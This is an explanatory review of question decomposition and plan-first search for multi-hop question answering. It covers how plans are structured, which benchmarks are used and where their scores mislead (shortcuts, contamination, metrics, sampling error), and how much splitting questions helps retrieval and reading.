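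A placeholder can also stand for a list. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses a "foreach" instruction that repeats a sub-question for every item in an earlier answer. One example asks which awards have gone to films produced by people born in 1910. The first step finds two people, the second finds three films they produced, and the third looks up the awards for each film. The sub-questions in such a plan are fixed, but the number of searches depends on the answers. A similar instruction could look up the father of every woman historians have proposed as Antiochus X's mother, although one candidate is unnamed and so can't be searched for by name.

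### How does the shape of a plan affect the work?

The placeholders in a plan determine the order in which the system answers the sub-questions. Wolfson and colleagues represent each sub-question as a point, with an arrow to it from every earlier sub-question it refers to. These points and arrows form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The system can answer a sub-question as soon as it has answered all the ones it refers to.

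Researchers call a question like the Antiochus one a bridge question, because the bridge entity connects its hops. Its plan is a chain, so no steps can run in parallel. The plan for a comparison question, such as whether Monet or Pissarro is older, has separate branches that meet only at the end. Other plans combine chains and branches. *Plan×RAG* (Verma, Midigeshi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the distance between the places that hosted the last two Men's Cricket World Cup finals. The plan finds the two places, then the coordinates of each, and then the distance.

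| Question | Shape | Sub-questions | Rounds if run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiochus X's maternal grandfather | Chain | 2 | 2 |
| Monet or Pissarro | Two branches and a comparison | 3 | 2 |
| Distance between World Cup finals | Two chains that join | 5 | 3 |

Plan×RAG answers all the sub-questions at one depth of the graph together and then moves to the next depth, so the number of rounds is the length of the longest chain. If every sub-question took the same time, it would finish the cricket question in three-fifths of the time needed to answer the sub-questions one by one. In practice, each round lasts as long as its slowest sub-question. APEX-Searcher answers its sub-questions strictly in order, so it can't save time by working on separate branches at once.

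Some of the final steps need no search. Once the record contains Monet's birth year, 1840, and Pissarro's, 1830, a model can compare them without looking anything up. Ordinary code can handle a few of these steps. In *Beyond the Answer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a program calculate lifespans from birth and death dates to prepare reference answers to questions about which of two people lived longer.

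The graph can also control what the model reads. Verma and colleagues define the answer to a sub-question q as

G(q) = f(G(Pa(q)), q, D_q)

where f is the language model, Pa(q) is the set of sub-questions that q depends on directly, and D_q is the set of passages retrieved for q. The model does not see answers from other branches. In APEX-Searcher, by contrast, the executor sees every earlier answer, whether or not the current sub-question refers to it.

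Keeping branches apart reduces distraction, but it can also hide a contradiction. Suppose a system is asked for the distance between the host cities of the last two Men's Cricket World Cup finals, which were Ahmedabad in 2023 and London in 2019. One branch searches for the last final and retrieves a current passage. The other searches for the final before it and retrieves a passage from 2020, which lists London as the last host and Melbourne as the one before. The system would then calculate the distance from Ahmedabad to Melbourne, even though each branch read its own passage correctly. A step-by-step agent would be more likely to notice the contradiction, because it would have both passages in its context.

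Some extra sub-questions serve as checks. Another question in *Plan×RAG* asks for the birth year of the coach who led the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks, an American football team, in his third season as their head coach. Asking who the coach was and when he was born would be enough to answer it. The published plan also asks when he started the job and whether 2007 was his third season. The system can run these two extra sub-questions in parallel once it has his name, Steve Spurrier. They aren't needed to find the answer, 1945, but they could reveal a false premise in the question.

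### Plans with unknowns in place of sub-questions

A planner can also write a plan as a set of facts with gaps. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TASR-RAG*, use triples, each of which consists of two things and the relation between them. Their example question asks which company developed the database used in Science Activity Planner, a piece of NASA software. The plan is:

1. (Science Activity Planner, uses, ?Database)
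2. (?Database, developed_by, ?Company)

A question mark indicates an unknown. After the first step, the system records "MySQL" as the value of ?Database in a table of known values, then substitutes it into every later triple containing ?Database. The Antiochus question would become (Antiochus X, has mother, ?Mother) and (?Mother, has father, ?Grandfather).

Sun and colleagues also have the model extract triples from each retrieved document, so that the system can match the plan against the evidence piece by piece. The score for a pair of triples is

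S = α × S_struct + (1 − α) × S_sem

where S_sem measures how close the two triples are in meaning, S_struct measures whether the things in them are of the same type, and α sets the balance between the two. In the database question, the type score favours facts that connect software to a company. It would help less with the Antiochus question, because a mother and a wife are both people, and the system would have to tell them apart by the relation.

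This method searches once, using the whole question, and then re-ranks the retrieved passages for each triple, so the plan affects which passages the model reads but not the search itself. If none of the retrieved passages names Cleopatra IV's father, re-ranking them for the second triple cannot turn up his name. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the search returned only three passages and none named him, though a longer list might have included one that did.

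### Which methods plan first?

Researchers often group these methods together because they all break a problem into parts. The table separates them by when the model writes those parts.

| Method | Year | What the model writes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDMR | 2020 | All the steps, with references to earlier answers | Plan-first |
| Self-Ask | 2022 | One follow-up question at a time | Step-by-step |
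| Least-to-Most | 2022 | A list of subproblems, then their solutions | Plan-first, without retrieval |
| Decomposed Prompting | 2022 | The next sub-question after each answer | Step-by-step |
| ReAct | 2022 | A thought and an action at each step | Step-by-step |
| IRCoT | 2022 | One sentence of reasoning between searches | Step-by-step |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2023 | A plan, then the solution | Plan-first, without retrieval |
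| Plan×RAG | 2024 | A graph of sub-questions | Plan-first |

QDMR is a notation for decomposing questions and does no searching. Wolfson and colleagues paid crowd workers to decompose questions about text, images and databases from ten earlier datasets, and released the results as BREAK, a dataset of 83,978 examples. The workers could decompose a question without knowing its answer or where to find it, as a planner must.

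Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model list the simpler problems within a hard one and solve them in order, always ending with the original question. Each solution was added to the context for the next problem. For the Antiochus question, the system would first ask the model to identify the mother, then ask the original question with her name in front of it. That can work when the model already knows the facts. But if a system sent the original question to a retriever unchanged, it would repeat the search that failed in Zhao and colleagues' run. A placeholder avoids this because the system replaces it with the mother's name before searching.

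*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) tells the model to divide the task into smaller subtasks and then carry them out. Its prompt has no worked examples, unlike those of Zhou and colleagues. One aim was to prevent the model from skipping steps. The paper left revising the plan to future work.

In Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in their work on the compositionality gap, the model writes a follow-up question, gets an answer, and then decides whether it needs another. It doesn't plan its questions in advance, because it writes the second after seeing the answer to the first. Mishra and colleagues describe Self-Ask as an extension of Least-to-Most and Plan-and-Solve, which is fair with respect to splitting questions but not planning.

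In IRCoT, from *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), the model writes a sentence of reasoning, and the system uses that sentence, rather than a sub-question, as the next query. If the model wrote "The mother of Antiochus X was probably Cleopatra IV", the retriever would look for passages similar to that sentence, and some of them might name Cleopatra IV's father. If the sentence named the wrong mother, the retriever would look for passages about the wrong woman.

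In Decomposed Prompting, the model writes one sub-question, receives the answer, and only then writes the next, until it signals that it has finished. This method is the easiest to misclassify, because the examples in its prompts use placeholders such as #1 and look like finished plans. Khot and colleagues give the example of finding the country of the company that made the roller coaster Lost Gravity. The model first writes a sub-question about which company made it, receives the answer "Mack Rides", and then writes one about which country Mack Rides is from. The second sub-question includes the company's name because the model had already received the first answer. Khot and colleagues contrast this with Least-to-Most, which has to identify all the subproblems at once.

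If Self-Ask or Decomposed Prompting beats a single search, that supports splitting the question, but it doesn't show whether the system should write all the sub-questions in advance. Even a ReAct agent can list every hop in its first thought, and in that run it would be following a plan it can revise.

### How does a designer obtain a planner?

The quicker way is to prompt an existing model. The prompt can contain only instructions, as in Plan-and-Solve, or include worked examples for the model to copy. For multi-hop questions, Khot and colleagues wrote decompositions of 20 questions by hand and put 15 of them in each prompt. Liu and colleagues have their planner identify the type of question before it writes a plan, because bridge and comparison questions need differently structured plans. A designer can revise a prompt in minutes and use it with a new model immediately. But the model may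 fail to follow part of the prompt, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did when it left the placeholder out of its second line.

The other way is to train the planner, usually on human-written decompositions, as Wolfson and colleagues did with BREAK. A question can have several good plans, but supervised fine-tuning trains the planner to match the one the annotator wrote. A planner that looked up Pissarro's birth date before Monet's would be penalised even though the order doesn't matter.

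Reinforcement learning can allow for such differences, depending on what the designer rewards. Chen and colleagues reward plans whose sub-questions match an annotator's in meaning, in any order. Rewarding only correct final answers would remove the need for annotated plans, but a good plan would then get no reward whenever the executor misread a passage. On the Antiochus question, whose reference answer is wrong, the planner would get no reward even if the executor made no mistakes.

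## What do multi-hop benchmarks measure, and where can their scores mislead?

Most experiments on planning use one or more of five benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with reference answers. Benchmark scores can mislead when a reference answer is wrong, as it is for the Antiochus question. Many of the other problems come from how researchers wrote the questions.

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which linked to the other, and asked them to write a question that needed both. For comparison questions, the researchers took the two articles from a list of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains. In one version of the test, a system receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors (paragraphs that resemble the question but don't help to answer it). In the other, it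 has to search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article.

Ho and colleagues generated the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA with a program that filled in templates, using 28 rules such as "a father's father is a grandfather". Some questions combine chains with a comparison, for example by asking which of two films has the older director.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. It joins two questions when the answer to one appears in the other, forming chains and branching graphs of up to four hops. Crowd workers then worded each chain or graph as a single question.

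Press and colleagues, who measured the compositionality gap, also released Bamboogle. According to Zhao and colleagues, its writers made each question by joining two unrelated facts about the topic of a random Wikipedia article. *ARBOR* (2026) describes the questions as hard for an ordinary search engine to answer directly.

Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (*Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, 2024) first tried using a language model to write the questions for FRAMES, but it invented material in more than 30% of them, so they used human annotators instead. Many FRAMES questions require arithmetic or reading a table as well as searching.

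| Benchmark | Questions | Hops | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | Which band did the Mother Love Bone singer who died shortly before *Apple* came out belong to earlier? (Malfunkshun) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | 2, or 4 for chains with a comparison | Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? (the 5th Earl) |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 | 2 to 4 | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? (pound sterling) |
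| Bamboogle | 125 | 2 | Who was the father of the "father of computer science"? (Julius Mathison Turing) |
| FRAMES | 824 | 2 to 15 articles | Who won the costume design Oscar sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor? (Lindy Hemming) |

The number of hops describes how researchers built a question, and a solver may need fewer. MuSiQue counts three hops in the question about Billy Giles: he died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound. A solver who already knows that people in Belfast pay in pounds needs only two. The question about the earls may need none, because a reader who knows that titles usually pass from father to son can subtract two from seven.

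### Why is MuSiQue harder?

A shortcut is any way of reaching the reference answer that skips a hop. Trivedi and colleagues explain the incentive to take shortcuts with a variant of the p^n formula. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and has probability r of answering the last sub-question correctly without the earlier answers. The model succeeds with probability p^k if it works through all k hops, and with probability r if it skips to the last one, regardless of the chain's length. At 80% per hop, it completes a four-hop chain correctly 41% of the time, so a model that can guess the last answer half the time does better by skipping the first three hops.

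To make r small, MuSiQue hid the bridge entity in each later sub-question and trained models to answer without it. One question asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia, and its second hop is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" With the name hidden, a model is asked only who succeeded somebody. MuSiQue discarded such sub-questions if the models could still answer them from a set of ten paragraphs, and only 26.5% remained. It also discarded opening sub-questions that a model could answer without reading anything.

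A model that could read only one paragraph before answering scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 32.0 on MuSiQue. (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, on a scale from 0 to 100.) On a version of MuSiQue built without the filter for hidden names, the same kind of model scored 59.2, so the filter accounts for most of the difference.

Scores by number of hops also suggest that MuSiQue measures chaining, at least in systems that work through one hop at a time. The researchers' best system answered sub-questions in sequence and scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. This is roughly the decline p^n predicts if each hop succeeds 75% of the time. Another model, which read everything at once, scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, which suggests it wasn't working through them.

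### Do the benchmarks still separate strong models?

*The Commercial Tax* (2026) calls MuSiQue the hardest widely used multi-hop benchmark with a fixed document collection, as of early 2026. Small open models still have plenty of room to improve on tests like these. For example, Zhao and colleagues' 2025 agent correctly answered less than 40% of the chained questions in one benchmark.

Scores for the strongest models of 2026 on these five benchmarks are scarce, and older models' scores are a poor guide to how they would perform. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in May 2024, answered 40.8% of FRAMES questions without searching and 66% with a multi-step search. When Krishna and colleagues gave it every article it needed, it still answered only 72.9%, and about 80% of the remaining errors were on questions involving numbers, tables or reformatting the answer. Better search planning would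 not have fixed those errors, and models have improved a lot at arithmetic since.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between systems long before scores reach 100. In tests by Trivedi and colleagues, people scored 84.5 F1 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. They lost points partly because they worded answers differently from the reference answers, so two models that score in the eighties may differ mainly in wording. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are therefore weak tests of the best current models. MuSiQue and FRAMES are probably better, but there is little evidence that they still distinguish between the best models.

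### How can one hop be enough?

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested how well a system could do on HotpotQA without combining information from different paragraphs. Their model read each of the ten supplied paragraphs separately and took its answer from the most promising one. It scored 67 F1, within three points of the best system on the public leaderboard. When the researchers withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs from human readers, human F1 fell only from 87 to 82.

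The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why.

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| One hop, because the distractors are weak | 35% | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any) |
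| One hop, because the question has spare clues | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It had only one founder) |
| One hop from the start | 8% | When did a particular album by Poison come out? |
| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | None given |

Yang and colleagues had estimated that 92% of the questions in the same part of HotpotQA were multi-hop. The two estimates probably differ because Yang and colleagues looked only at the questions, while Min and colleagues judged each question together with its ten paragraphs.

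Weak distractors matter less when a system has to search. The one actress with a government post is much easier to spot among ten paragraphs than in all of Wikipedia. When the single-paragraph model relied on retrieved paragraphs, its F1 fell to 38. Much of that fall came from the retriever missing the right paragraphs, since adding them to 500 retrieved ones raised the score to 53. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) says single-hop reasoning can answer nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. That figure appears to be the sum of the 35% and 26% in the table, so it applies to bridge questions with ten supplied paragraphs and overstates the problem for search agents.

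In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) gave two models each whole question from ComplexWebQuestions, an earlier benchmark, and, separately, each of its two hops. Both models did slightly better on the whole questions than on the first hops. UnifiedQA, which answers from memory, got 33.3% of the whole questions and 32.9% of the first hops exactly right. RAG, which read passages that the researchers had chosen to contain the answers, got 60.3% and 58.7%. This is strange because the whole question should be harder if a model has to get through the first hop to answer it.

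Scoring explains part of this. Many first hops in ComplexWebQuestions ask for a list. For example, one question asks which of Reggie Bush's 2011 teams had won a particular Super Bowl. A model has to name both the Miami Dolphins and the New Orleans Saints to get the first hop right, but only the Saints to get the whole question right. On pure chains, like the Antiochus question, RAG did score lower on the whole question (60.5%) than on the first hop (76.2%).

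Even so, 60.5% is higher than we would expect if the model answered the two hops in sequence. RAG got 61.2% of the second hops right when the question included the correct first answer, and 76.2% of 61.2% is 47%. Shortcuts could explain the difference, as could familiarity, because a model that knows one fact about a famous subject is likely to know the next.

### What do shortcuts do to a comparison of planning methods?

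Multi-hop benchmark scores can understate the benefit of splitting questions into sub-questions because they include questions that single-hop models can solve. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, trained models only on single-hop questions and found that they could solve 3,426 of the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's development set, the part that researchers usually test on. The paper's own system, DecompRC, which splits questions into sub-questions, beat a similar model that doesn't by 5.4 F1 points on the questions that the single-hop models had failed, but by only 1.3 points on the ones they had solved. The published gain of 3.5 points for the whole set is an average of the two.

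Shortcuts can also make planning look harmful. If a model already knows the final answer, a plan that makes it look up the bridge entity first adds a search that can go wrong. This harm is real, since users with easy questions would see it too, but it reveals little about questions that need several hops. A benchmark's average depends on how many questions of each kind it includes.

### How do exact match and F1 go wrong?

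Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference after minor tidying, such as removing punctuation. F1 combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Neither measures whether the answer is true. All the answers in this table score zero on exact match. Trivedi and colleagues give the Obama example, and the others apply the same formula.

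| Answer | Reference | Is the answer right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Barack Obama | Barack Obama | Yes | 0.80 |
| John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | No, it stops one hop early | 0.83 |
| Ptolemy VIII | Ptolemy IX Lathyros | Probably | 0.40 |
| Ptolemy IX | Ptolemy IX Lathyros | Probably not | 0.80 |

A system that skips a hop in the question about the earls gets more credit than one that correctly names Barack Obama with his title. Exact match avoids that problem but is sensitive to how an answer is phrased. Agents trained with exact match as their reward, such as Zhao and colleagues' agent, learn to give short answers in the benchmark's format. A prompted planner can find the same fact but score zero because it replies in a full sentence.

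Another language model can grade the meaning of the answer instead. The grader that Krishna and colleagues used for FRAMES agreed with people 96% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about 33 of the 824 questions, enough to create a gap of a point or two between two systems if the mistakes tend to favour one of them.

### How big a gap can chance produce?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders could have written, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

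√(p(1 − p) / n)

Bamboogle has 125 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 125), or 4.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 49%. Larger benchmarks give more precise scores, but researchers often use only part of them. *ARBOR* uses 200 questions from each of three larger benchmarks, and *ConRAG* (2026) uses 1,000.

| Test set | Questions | Standard error at 40% |
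|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 4.4 points |
| A sample as in *ARBOR* | 200 | 3.5 points |
| MuSiQue development set, four-hop questions only | 405 | 2.4 points |
| FRAMES | 824 | 1.7 points |
| A sample as in *ConRAG* | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| MuSiQue development set | 2,417 | 1.0 point |
| HotpotQA development set | 7,405 | 0.6 points |

Bamboogle has 125 questions, so a gap of 1.6 points between two systems is two questions. Because both systems answer the same questions, the gap depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 20 of these, and the planning system wins 11 of them to the other's 9. If each system were equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would occur 82% of the time.

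These figures account only for variation from the choice of questions. The same system can also score differently on a second run, and retraining the same model from a different random start can produce a better or worse planner. Readers can't estimate either effect from a paper that reports one run of one trained model.

### Did both methods have the same resources?

Copying a rival method's score from its original paper can save researchers a lot of work, but the earlier system may have used a weaker language model or a different retriever.

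Papers that report scores on the same benchmark may have searched different collections. *ConRAG* builds its collections from the useful and distracting paragraphs that come with its 1,000 questions, which gives between 6,119 and 11,656 passages per benchmark, a tiny fraction of Wikipedia. Small collections also differ between papers. The HotpotQA collection released with LogicRAG, a rival system, was not the size its paper reported, so *ConRAG* reran LogicRAG.

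Differences in search budget can also make scores misleading. On FRAMES, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro four retrieved articles instead of two raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% without any planning. Even with equal numbers of searches, a plan-first system may make more model calls, as it did on the Antiochus question. The fairest comparison would give both methods the same number of tokens and repeat the test at several budgets, because a method that does better with a small budget may do worse with a large one.

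### Has the planner learned how the questions were made?

MuSiQue includes the sub-questions its builders combined to make each question, which makes it convenient for training planners. A planner trained on those sub-questions learns to split questions well, but it also learns the builders' habits, such as treating Belfast and Northern Ireland as separate hops. Users' questions don't follow those habits, so the planner's MuSiQue score can overstate how well it handles them.

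The system in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) gets even more help, because its planner reads the number of hops from MuSiQue's label for each question and asks for exactly that many sub-questions. This protects it from two of the main mistakes a planner can make, leaving out a hop and adding a useless one. Users' questions don't come with such labels, so the system's MuSiQue score overstates how well it would plan in practice.

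Training on a benchmark's ordinary questions and answers gives a milder advantage. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) trains on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and includes both in its tests. *REX-RAG* (2025) also trains on HotpotQA, but labels its result there as in-domain and reports 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle separately as out-of-domain. If a gain from planning appears only on the benchmarks a system trained on, the planner has probably learned their format.

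Researchers have to check for overlap between training and evaluation questions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which trains its model on MuSiQue's sub-questions but tests it without them, found and removed 22 training questions that matched a development question or one of its parts.

### Could the model have seen the answers?

A language model may have read a benchmark's questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* points out that MuSiQue is vulnerable to this because its questions never change. MuSiQue's single-hop questions had also been public for some time before Trivedi and colleagues combined them.

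The MuSiQue paper shows how much overlap between training and test questions can raise scores. The researchers normally kept the facts in the two sets apart. When they divided the questions at random instead, a model that could read only one paragraph rose from 32.0 to 85.1 F1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5. They trained these small models on MuSiQue itself, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a large model that has read the web. Direct measurements for current models are missing.

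Wikipedia is in most models' training data, so a model can also know the facts without having seen the questions. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of FRAMES questions correctly without searching. A better search plan adds little on questions a model can already answer, and testing the model without search gives a rough estimate of how many there are.

Answers go out of date too. When annotators checked the FRAMES questions three months after writing them, 5.5% of the answers were no longer true, and Krishna and colleagues removed those questions. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) drops questions whose answers may have changed since the researchers collected its documents. Without such a check, an agent that searches the live web can lose marks for giving the current answer.

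### What about questions people would really ask?

Benchmark questions often read as if the writer already knew the answer. For *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) tried to collect more natural questions by asking crowd workers what a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur cook, might want to know. One of the resulting 1,315 questions is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to be led by a woman. In a blind study, 18 graduate students rated the MoNaCo questions as much more natural than those from HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

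MoNaCo's questions also have more varied structures. In samples of 200 questions, the researchers counted 30 different sequences of operations in MuSiQue, 36 in HotpotQA and 119 in MoNaCo. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4o split the questions from the older benchmarks, while people split those from MoNaCo. Still, a planner that has learned MuSiQue's few patterns would encounter many new ones in MoNaCo. The median MoNaCo question also needs evidence from 12 Wikipedia pages, often to check the same thing for every item in a list. Success on two-hop chains is weak evidence that a planner could handle such questions.

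In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 61.2 F1 on MoNaCo and GPT-5 scored 60.1. Splitting the question seemed to help models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.0 to 55.1 when its prompt included worked examples with every intermediate question and answer, but just telling it to think step by step made no difference. All these models answered from memory, and Wolfson and colleagues did not test systems that search in several steps, so MoNaCo doesn't yet show whether writing a plan before searching helps with natural questions.

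### A checklist for claimed gains

When a paper reports that planning improved a score, these questions help to decide how much the result is worth:

1. Did the researchers run both methods themselves, with the same model, retriever and document collection?
2. Did both methods have the same budget of tokens, as well as of searches?
3. How many questions does the gap amount to, and did it survive repeated runs?
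4. Is the gain larger on questions that a single-hop model fails?
5. How well does the model do with no search at all?
6. Did the planner train on the benchmark's own sub-questions, or know the number of hops?
7. Does the gain remain when a grader judges meaning instead of wording?

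## Does splitting a question help a model find and read the evidence?

Splitting a question could improve both retrieval and reading. A retriever may find better passages for a short, specific query than for a long one, and a model that already has the right passages may read them more accurately if it looks for one fact at a time. A search agent both retrieves and reads, so we can't tell from its score which step improved. Simpler experiments that split the question without an agent can measure the two effects separately.

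### Does splitting help when the passages are supplied?

In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) tested reading by giving models the text they needed. They used three small models of the time (BART, T5 and UnifiedQA-v2) and questions from HotpotQA and DROP, a benchmark that often requires counting or arithmetic. The sub-questions came from the BREAK dataset, where crowd workers wrote them. Researchers call human-written sub-questions like these an oracle decomposition, and use them to measure how much a correct plan would help.

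One question asks who co-founded View Askew Productions and produced numerous movies starring Jason Lee. A model could answer it in three ways:

1. Answer the whole question directly.
2. Answer "Who co-founded View Askew Productions?", then "Who produced numerous movies with Jason Lee?", then say who is in both answers.
3. Answer the whole question with labels in front of it for the operations it needs, here "select" and "intersection".

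With all the training data, neither kind of decomposition reliably beat the direct method for any model on either benchmark. T5 got 34.0% of the DROP questions exactly right with the direct method and 33.7% with the labels. The basic version of the second method did clearly worse, because when the final answer is wrong, training adjusts only how the model handles the last sub-question, so the model never learns from mistakes in the earlier ones. When the model was shown all the earlier steps, the second method did about as well as the direct method.

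Sub-questions did help when training data was scarce. Wei and colleagues gave human-written sub-questions to models that could already answer simple questions but had not been trained on HotpotQA. They compared these with models trained to answer directly on increasing numbers of HotpotQA examples. The direct method overtook the sub-questions between 100 and 250 examples for UnifiedQA-v2, and between 250 and 500 for T5, so having human-written sub-questions for every question helped only about as much as a few hundred training examples.

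The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers from the untrained models that used sub-questions. In 40% of them, an early mistake carried through to the final answer. For example, one question was whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The passage calls Deerhunter an American rock band, but the model answered yes to the sub-question about it. The last step combined the two sub-answers correctly, but the final answer was wrong because of the earlier mistake. Another 18% went wrong only at the last step. The remaining 42% came from flaws in the benchmark. In one case, the answer "Kevin Pollak" was marked wrong because the reference was "Kevin Elliot Pollak". Excluding those, early mistakes account for 20 of 29 errors, or 69%. There is no matching breakdown for the direct method, so these figures don't show that step-by-step reading fails more often than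 direct reading.

### Why did another experiment find large gains?

Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) reported in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* that splitting questions by hand helped GPT-3 a lot. They split 50 questions from each of eight datasets and gave GPT-3 the sub-questions, with a calculator for the arithmetic. The table shows F1 scores for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Type of question | Whole question | Human sub-questions |
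|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop reading | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 53.0 | 78.2 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no, with unstated steps | 63.2 | 84.6 |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems | 61.8 | 78.8 |
| MathQA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 31.1 | 82.5 |

The 51-point gain on MathQA is less impressive than it looks. One problem asks for the length of a train that travels at 180 km/h and passes a pole in 6 seconds. Its two "sub-questions" were instructions to multiply 180 by 0.2778, which converts the speed to metres per second, and then multiply the result by 6. The researchers took these steps from a formula supplied with the dataset, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. SVAMP is a better test because GPT-3 still had to find the numbers in the text, although a person had chosen what to do with them. On HotpotQA, the closest of these datasets to a search task,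 exact match rose from 70% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of 50.

The two papers' main results conflict less than they appear to. GPT-3's prompt contained at most a few examples, and Wei and colleagues also found that sub-questions helped in that setting. GPT-3 also had a calculator and sub-questions that the researchers had written with it in mind.

Patel and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the sub-questions and RoBERTa, a much smaller model, answer them. On HotpotQA, human sub-questions had raised RoBERTa's F1 from 32.1 to 49.5. With GPT-3's sub-questions, it fell from 32.7 to 14.1. On DROP it fell from 22.8 to 3.8, and only the SVAMP score improved, from 7.4 to 17.4. GPT-3 often chose the wrong arithmetic operation or wrote sub-questions that didn't fit together. RoBERTa answered both the human and the GPT-3 sub-questions, so most of the difference on HotpotQA must come from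 the quality of the sub-questions.

All these models are now obsolete. Language models of late 2026 have been trained on far more multi-step questions than GPT-3 was, and reasoning models write out intermediate steps without being asked. Both differences make newer models more like the trained models that gained nothing from sub-questions, so supplying sub-questions probably helps them less when they already have the evidence. Models that answer without reasoning first may still benefit, since worked decompositions raised GPT-4o's score on MoNaCo, although it was answering from memory.

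### How much does splitting improve retrieval?

The case for splitting looks stronger when a system has to find its evidence. A search for "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?" may return a general article about the solar system, while separate searches for the moons of Mars and the moons of Venus should return a page about each. The example comes from Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, who built a pipeline around this idea:

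1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, writes up to five sub-questions.
2. The retriever fetches ten passages for each sub-question and ten for the original question.
3. The program merges the results and removes duplicates.
4. A reranker, a slower model that reads a query and a passage together, scores each passage against the original question.
5. The language model reads the ten best passages and writes the answer.

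Their headline result was a 36.7% improvement in MRR@10 over a single search with no reranker. MRR, or mean reciprocal rank, measures how near the top of the list the first correct passage appears. A question scores 1 if the first correct passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the rank of the first correct passage for question i. A question scores zero in MRR@10 if no correct passage appears in the top ten. For example, if the first correct passage is at rank 1 for one question and rank 4 for another, and a third question has none in the top ten, the MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.42.

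The pipeline adds sub-questions and a reranker, so the researchers also tested each alone. They measured retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark for finding evidence spread over several documents, and final answers on HotpotQA.

| System | MRR@10 | Some correct passage in the top ten | HotpotQA answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 0.464 | 78.1% | 31.3 |
| With sub-questions | 0.498 | 81.0% | 32.3 |
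| With reranker | 0.574 | 78.1% | 32.9 |
| With both | 0.635 | 87.2% | 35.0 |

Sub-questions raised MRR by 0.034 without the reranker and by 0.061 with it. Based on the average of these two figures, sub-questions account for about 28% of the total MRR gain and the reranker for the rest. By the same calculation, sub-questions account for about 42% of the F1 gain. The paper reports the total F1 gain as 11.6%, but it amounts to 3.7 points. Sub-questions and the reranker help each other because sub-questions bring in passages that a single search misses, along with many irrelevant ones that the reranker can rank lower.

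Even the smaller share may overstate how much splitting helps. The reranker received up to 60 passages when the search used five sub-questions and the original question, but only 20 without the sub-questions. Some of the gain could come from the larger pool, and a test that gave the reranker 60 passages retrieved with the original question alone would show how much.

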